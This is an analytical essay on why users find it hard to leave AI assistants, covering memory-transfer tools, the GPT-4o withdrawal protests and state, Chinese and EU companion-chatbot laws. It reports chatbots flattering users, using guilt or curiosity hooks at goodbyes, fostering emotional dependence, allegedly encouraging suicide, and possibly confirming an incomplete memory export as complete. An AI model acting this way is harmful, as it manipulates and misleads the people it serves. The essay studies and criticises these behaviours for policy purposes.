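An assistant that has stored three years of someone's conversations can remind them what they decided about their mother's care or which arguments with their manager went badly. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue that such stored memory makes leaving hard psychologically as well as practically. Their argument is theoretical and not backed by data.

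Friends forget most of what they tell each other, so neither has much of an advantage, but an assistant can keep everything. Users gradually let it remember things for them, until they depend on its record of their lives, while the company doesn't depend on their memory at all. If they can't take that record to another assistant, they lose a record of part of their past when they switch. They may also come to believe that they couldn't manage without it. Dorri and Zwick predict that these obstacles to switching will help the leading companies keep their market share, and that rights to transfer data will weaken the effect.

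The practical part of this claim is plausible. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes moving saved context as the main challenge and says there is little else to learn. The psychological part has less support. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, memory didn't make a chatbot more engaging or likeable, although a month may be too short for users to build up much that they would miss. A better test would offer a randomly chosen group of long-standing users a reliable way to transfer their history, then compare how many of them left with how many left among users who weren't offered it.

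### What the transfer tools leave behind

Companies that want a rival's customers have started to build tools that help people switch. When Google introduced its version in March 2026, Sanglaji acknowledged in *Make the switch* (2026) that it "can feel daunting" to start again with an assistant "that doesn't know you".

Moving memories to another assistant is simple. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user copies a prepared prompt into the old assistant, asking it to list everything it has stored or learned about them. They paste the answer into Claude, which turns it into separate memories they can review. Google's tool works in much the same way. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Gemini also accepts whole chat histories, which the user downloads from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads as a compressed file of up to 5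 gigabytes.

Much can be lost in the move, because the old assistant writes the list and the new one receives only what is on it. Anthropic's prompt includes a request to confirm that the list is complete, but the old assistant may do so even if it has left something out. Anthropic describes the feature as experimental and warns that Claude, whose memory focuses on work, may not keep unrelated personal details, so a programmer's coding preferences should survive the move better than a lonely person's account of their divorce.

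Gemini can't import project files, and Thurrott's *Google Makes it Easier to Switch to Gemini* says that images and other files made in the old app don't transfer either. The import tool is only for adults with personal accounts. Google's help page says it isn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, although Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announces it for British users. Google may use imported chats to train its models, which is a reason for caution before moving years of private conversations.

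These tools copy memories without removing them from the old service, so they make it easier to use two assistants at once as well as to switch. None of them can copy the old model's manner.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, people kept their accounts and past conversations but lost the model that had been answering them. This forced switch within one company's product gives some idea of how much the model itself mattered to them.

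| Date | What happened in ChatGPT |
| --- | --- |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o without notice |
| 8 August 2025 | Sam Altman promises to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers |
| 12 August 2025 | All paying users can choose it again |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ordinary chats |
| 3 April 2026 | It leaves the custom chatbots of business and education customers |

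Willison (2025), writing in the first days after the withdrawal, reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that many of the complaints on Reddit came from people who used GPT-4o for role play, creative work or emotional conversations. Altman reversed the decision within about a day and promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. Users got 15 days' notice when OpenAI later withdrew the model.

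The reversal brought GPT-4o back only for paying users. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model partway through, whichever model the user had picked.

OpenAI (2026) justified the final retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In a product with hundreds of millions of users, that is hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure probably understates demand because only paying users could choose the model. OpenAI also said it had made newer models warmer and easier to customise in response to the protests.

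### What the protesters wanted

Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. One person wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

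Few posts described moving to another company's assistant. Lai thinks this is because users saw their companion as inseparable from the model. They couldn't take a companion like Rui to Gemini, so they could only demand his return. On this view, even a perfect transfer of the companion's memories would not have helped.

Some users were angry that they had been given no choice. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", about half also appealed to users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Posts that complained of losing a choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or attachment. People might have protested in similar terms about the sudden removal of any feature.

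For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the hashtag for eight months and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Only 2.3% of the posts with enough content to classify were mainly about alternatives. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% cited its style or the quality of its replies, and 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared history of working together. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to classify the posts, and has so far checked only the reasons against a human reader, on 200 posts.

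The share of posts that show attachment varies considerably with who is posting and how researchers classify the posts. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found attachment in 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English posts from the first 48 hours.

It is also unclear what the newer models lacked. Protesters called them cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT generations, disputes that they had lost empathy. If that is right, people may have missed the older models' familiar manner more than any greater empathy.

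The lack of posts about switching is weak evidence that few people switched. Someone who moved to Claude in August had little reason to spend the autumn posting #keep4o. Other users apparently cared more about the model than about OpenAI's app, and looked for a way to keep it without ChatGPT. OpenAI still offered versions of GPT-4o to developers, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people were making their own replacements before the February deadline.

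Something similar happened in 2023, when Replika removed erotic role play and users spoke of losing their companions. The app and its characters remained but behaved differently, and research that Lai summarises found that users felt betrayed by the company. Unlike Replika, GPT-4o was a general-purpose assistant, so people can evidently form such bonds with a product that wasn't marketed as a companion. When Soulmate, another companion app, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service. Others felt that it belonged to Soulmate and mourned it. Users' ability to switch may therefore depend partly on whether they think their companion can exist outside the original app.

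### Whether agreeableness prevents switching

Many people can leave an assistant quickly if they want to. After OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the previous day (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Claude overtook ChatGPT as the top app in the US that weekend (Axios, 2026, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*). However, people who uninstall the app may still keep their subscriptions or use the website.

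The reasons for Claude's rise are also disputed. Apptopia (2026), which tracks app use, attributes the rise mostly to a better product and advertising for the app. Claude had been gaining since late January, well before the agreement, and its churn had fallen by 20 percentage points in seven months. OpenAI also announced the end of GPT-4o in late January, so the timing alone doesn't show what caused the gains. Neither explanation shows whether a more flattering ChatGPT would have kept more of its users.

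To test whether an assistant's agreeableness affects switching, researchers would have to make a real assistant more or less agreeable for randomly chosen users and record whether they moved to a rival. No known experiment has done both. Conlon and Schwardmann, and Ibrahim and colleagues, let people choose between chatbots, but these were experimental versions with no stored history, and users gave up nothing by leaving one. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 reportedly made people return more often, but those who also used other assistants may not have used them any less.

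The experiment would need to last for months and track every assistant that participants use, with their permission. It should include newcomers and people with years of stored conversations. If agreeableness kept only the second group from leaving, having to start again with another assistant would probably be part of the reason.

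## Rules and design changes meant to make leaving easier

Companies can change how they train a chatbot or how its app works, and several governments now require some of these changes, mostly to protect children. There is less evidence that these changes work than there is for the problems they address. The most widely required change is a notice that the user is talking to a machine, which most users already know.

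### Changing what the chatbot learns

One remedy is to stop rewarding replies for keeping people talking. Experiments at two companies come close to testing this. Meta's assistant scored higher on helpfulness without training on "love" reactions, and Chai retained more users by avoiding replies that people reject than by training its model to elicit more messages. But retention also counts people who stay out of habit. A better target might be whether users think the next day that the time was well spent. Their answers would be slower and more expensive to collect than clicks, and many users would ignore the question.

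Companies have also written guidelines against reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to include the aim of respecting users' relationships with other people. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. Anthropic's aim is broader, because it would also rule out hooks that bring back users whose other relationships are fine.

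A written aim doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will follow it. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models with messages chosen to provoke bad replies. The chatbots presented themselves as a source of comfort or a substitute for other people in 63% of the checks for that behaviour, and flattered the user in 54% of the checks for flattery.

Progress also varies between companies. Grok's overall rate of broken rules fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months, while the rate for Anthropic's Opus models fell only from 30.8% to 28.6% between February and September 2026. Grok 4.7 came out after the researchers published their test messages, so its developers could have trained on them. But it also did best on longer conversations that the researchers kept private, which suggests the improvement is real.

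### Plain goodbyes, a choice of tone and bans

Having the chatbot say a plain goodbye is the product change with the most direct experimental support. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people left sooner when the chatbot did this than when it tried to keep them. Users who want to carry on still can, so the change is hard to call paternalistic. However, it doesn't help someone who leaves easily but comes back ten minutes later.

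Letting people choose a chatbot's tone respects their preferences, but it probably offers little protection against attachment. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants found a moderately friendly chatbot the most engaging and became most attached to it, so many people would presumably choose the tone that makes it hardest to leave.

Character.AI went much further in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. A ban like this covers only one app, so teenagers can still start similar conversations with a general-purpose assistant. Researchers would have to track the teenagers as well as the app's usage to find out whether the ban helps.

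Bans can also hurt people who rely on a companion chatbot. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), which analyses users' accounts, finds that people describe loss and emotional harm when an update disrupts their relationship with a chatbot. Other users in the study gave up AI because they thought it was harming them. The distress is a good reason to give people notice and a way to keep their conversations, but a weaker reason to leave a harmful product unchanged, since people can also be distressed at losing something that is bad for them.

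### What American states require

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Ten add protections for minors, which often include limits on manipulative engagement. Adults get little beyond the disclosure and the crisis procedure.

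Telling users they are talking to an AI is unlikely to make leaving much easier. The people who stayed to argue with the chatbot in De Freitas and colleagues' study already knew it was an AI, as did the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who felt sad about losing theirs.

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since January 2026. It requires a break reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors, but doesn't restrict how the chatbot tries to keep them from leaving. SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, replaces SB 243's special duties towards minors with stricter ones.

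The new law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) limits under-18s by default to one hour per session and two hours per day. It also requires notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, flattering a child excessively, simulating romantic interest or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

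The limits begin on 1 July 2027. The deletion has no separate effective date, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after signing, so it probably applies from 1 January 2027. The state therefore appears to require no break reminders in the first half of 2027.

New York has two laws. The first, in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires companion apps to tell users of any age, at the start and at least every three hours, that they aren't communicating with a human. The notice doesn't have to suggest a break. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second on 28 October 2026, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). That law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bans companies from offering under-18s twelve kinds of feature, including flattery,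 emotional appeals and suggestions that the chatbot has human emotions. It sets no time limits.

Oregon and Washington have the most specific rules about goodbyes. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) covers both states' laws and California's SB 243. Oregon also bans "variable rewards" that reinforce behaviour or maximise engagement, and Washington bans chatbots from prompting users to return for emotional support.

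| Law | Time rules | Rules on engagement | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 243 (in force) | Break reminder every 3 hours for known minors | None | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1119 (mostly from July 2027) | 1 hour per session and 2 per day for minors, unless a parent changes it | No discouraging breaks or excessive praise | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; harmed children can sue |
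| New York, 2025 law (in force) | Notice every 3 hours that the chatbot isn't human | None | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, 2026 law (from January 2027) | None | No flattery, emotional appeals or simulated feelings with minors | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |
| Oregon (from January 2027) | Break reminder every 3 hours for minors | No guilt at a goodbye or variable rewards with minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
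| Washington (from January 2027) | Notice that the chatbot isn't human every hour for minors and every 3 hours for others | No guilt at a goodbye, excessive praise or discouraging breaks with minors | Consumer protection law, including private suits |

The New York State Senate's *Enforcement* is the source for the daily penalty under the state's 2025 law.

### The hook that some laws miss

Oregon's law covers chatbots that respond to a goodbye with simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, or with other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy. Washington's law covers much the same replies. These rules fit "Please don't leave, I need you!" very well, but they fit "before you go, I want to say one more thing" much less well because that reply appeals to curiosity.

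That is a serious gap because the curiosity hook was the most effective in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments and didn't put people off the app. Companies already had a commercial reason to avoid guilt, which did put people off. Washington and California also ban discouraging minors from taking breaks, and that ban might cover the curiosity hook if a court reads it broadly.

A simpler rule would require a chatbot to answer a clear goodbye with a goodbye and no new question or offer. A regulator could check compliance by sending a few hundred farewells and reading the replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did. The rule would need an exception for people who may be saying goodbye because they intend to kill themselves.

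### China and the European Union

China's rules protect adults as well as children. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published them on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" but not tools for customer service, work, education or research, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).

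Companies must remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Just Security, an American law and policy website, reports that companies may not cater to users so excessively that they become dependent, or manipulate users' emotions to push them into decisions against their own interests. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and must build a mode for minors with time limits and alerts to guardians. The draft rules also required convenient ways to exit and barred companies from obstructing users who wanted to leave, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

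Some companies responded to China's AI companion rules by withdrawing products. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen disabled user-created characters and assistants. The rules target emotional companionship, but people who had built tutors lost them too. Doubao gave users until 15 October to view their data, while Qwen's users were to lose access to their past conversations. Many users protested losing their chat histories. Rules meant to limit dependence therefore led to the kind of sudden separation that distresses dependent users most.

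The European Union's AI Act is broader but harder to apply to ordinary hooks. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age. Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An extra minute of conversation is clearly not significant harm, so a regulator would have to show that many such minutes together cause it. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to deal with dark patterns and addictive design more directly.

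### Whom a timer would reach

Most time-based rules start counting when a conversation begins. That suits people who talk all evening, but dependence may show up more in how often people open the app. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, dependent young adults reported using chatbots "several times a day", and only five of them used chatbots for companionship. Many people who feel dependent may therefore be using a general-purpose assistant briefly for practical tasks.

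Suppose three 16-year-olds use a companion app in different ways.

| Use in one day | Oregon | Washington | China (rule for all ages) | California's default limits from July 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One conversation of 2 hours 50 minutes | No reminder | Notices after 1 and 2 hours | Reminder after 2 hours | Session ends after 1 hour |
| Five conversations of 25 minutes | No reminder | Notices only at the start | No reminder | Access ends 20 minutes into the fifth |
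| Forty conversations of 2 minutes | No reminder | Notices only at the start | No reminder | Neither limit reached |

Only California's daily limit adds up time across separate visits, and even that limit misses a user who opens the app forty times a day. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour reminder would probably never have appeared. California's law also doesn't define a continuous session, so it is unclear whether a child who has used up the hour can start again a minute later.

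Users can dismiss a reminder with one tap. OpenAI has shown break reminders in long ChatGPT sessions since August 2025, but counting the reminders shown doesn't measure whether anyone stops. A useful trial would randomly assign people to a reminder, a limit they set themselves or neither, and measure their total use across all chatbots for several months. The optional limits that Allcott and colleagues tested on social media cut use by 16%. This result makes self-chosen limits look promising, but it is weak evidence about reminders that users didn't ask for.

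China's rules take another approach, with a pop-up that appears when a user shows signs of dependence. This could catch frequent short visits, but accurate detection is difficult when the problem is rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. With 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.15% would be about 1.8 million people.

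Among 100,000 such users, 150 would show these signs. If a detector found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would correctly warn 135 people and mistakenly warn about 1,000. People who receive mistaken warnings may learn to ignore them. On a companion app where 15% of users were strongly attached, only about 6% of the same detector's warnings would be mistaken, so the approach makes more sense for the services that China's rules cover.

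### How precisely a law can define manipulation

New York's 2026 law has drawn the most criticism for vagueness. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank: a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" may be encouraging the child or breaking the law's ban on flattery. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, warns that the law might lead companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools and may violate the constitutional right to free speech.

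The law covers features that produce a banned reply "at any point" in an interaction, and it is unclear whether one unexpected reply is enough. If so, compliance would be nearly impossible. Even if a chatbot flattered users in one reply per thousand, a person who sent 26 messages a week, ChatGPT's average in 2025, would have a 74% chance of receiving at least one such reply within a year. California avoids this problem by asking for "reasonable measures", a standard that is fairer to companies but lets more bad replies through. It also adds independent audits.

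The ban on using old personal information could also prevent a chatbot from warning a minor about a health risk. It covers anything the minor said about their health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. In another example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. Under the ban, the chatbot might have to ignore the allergy when it answers. The ban's benefit is also uncertain, since memory didn't make Kirk and colleagues' chatbot more engaging.

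Critics made similar complaints about other versions of these laws. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argued in *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) that rules should rest on concrete, testable product features. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of New York's bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools.

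It is reasonable to ask for testable rules, and legislators can write them in some cases. In a small check by Huang and colleagues, two human readers almost always agreed on what counted as an engagement hook, so people can apparently apply a written definition fairly consistently.

The case for exempting general-purpose assistants is weaker. People form attachments to ChatGPT as well as to Replika, and an exemption based on how a company markets its product would leave attached ChatGPT users uncovered. Companies also have a commercial interest in which products are exempt. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

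### Deciding for users

A law that stops a 15-year-old's conversation with a chatbot after an hour overrides what the teenager wants, and may be bad for them if they have nobody else to talk to that evening. Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that legislators are copying ineffective measures from social media regulation, such as age verification and blanket bans, and risk cutting children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms.

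California's approach partly addresses this objection because a parent can raise the limits. But a teenager whose parents won't link an account is stuck with the defaults, and those parents may be the reason the teenager wants someone to talk to. A rule about how the chatbot behaves, such as one requiring a plain goodbye, avoids this problem because it leaves the teenager free to keep talking.

Laws written for children can also restrict adults. New York's 2026 law requires companies to use an approved method, not just the user's word, to establish that a user isn't a minor before offering the features it bans for minors. Adults who would rather not prove their age will therefore get the children's version, which some may prefer. California lets companies apply most of the protections for children to everyone instead of checking ages.

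Ambrose points out that different state rules also complicate compliance. Companies may respond by adopting the strictest version everywhere. Gluck suggests that some companies may show Washington's hourly notice for minors to all users, because that is simpler than working out who is under 18.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The inquiry gathers information and doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The answers could be valuable because outside researchers rarely see how companies weigh engagement against other goals.

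Levy reports that the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). Florida had filed its own suit in June. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

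Private plaintiffs have made related claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to do it. According to Huang and colleagues, he first used ChatGPT for homework and only later began to confide in it. If that is right, a law that exempted homework tools could have failed to cover his use of it.

A court could decide these cases without ruling on whether ChatGPT is too hard to leave. Consumer protection claims often depend on what a company told customers, so OpenAI could lose for overstating its product's safety even if nothing in the design prolonged conversations. The states could also lose, even though some users found it very hard to stop, if they can't show that OpenAI misled users or caused the harm.
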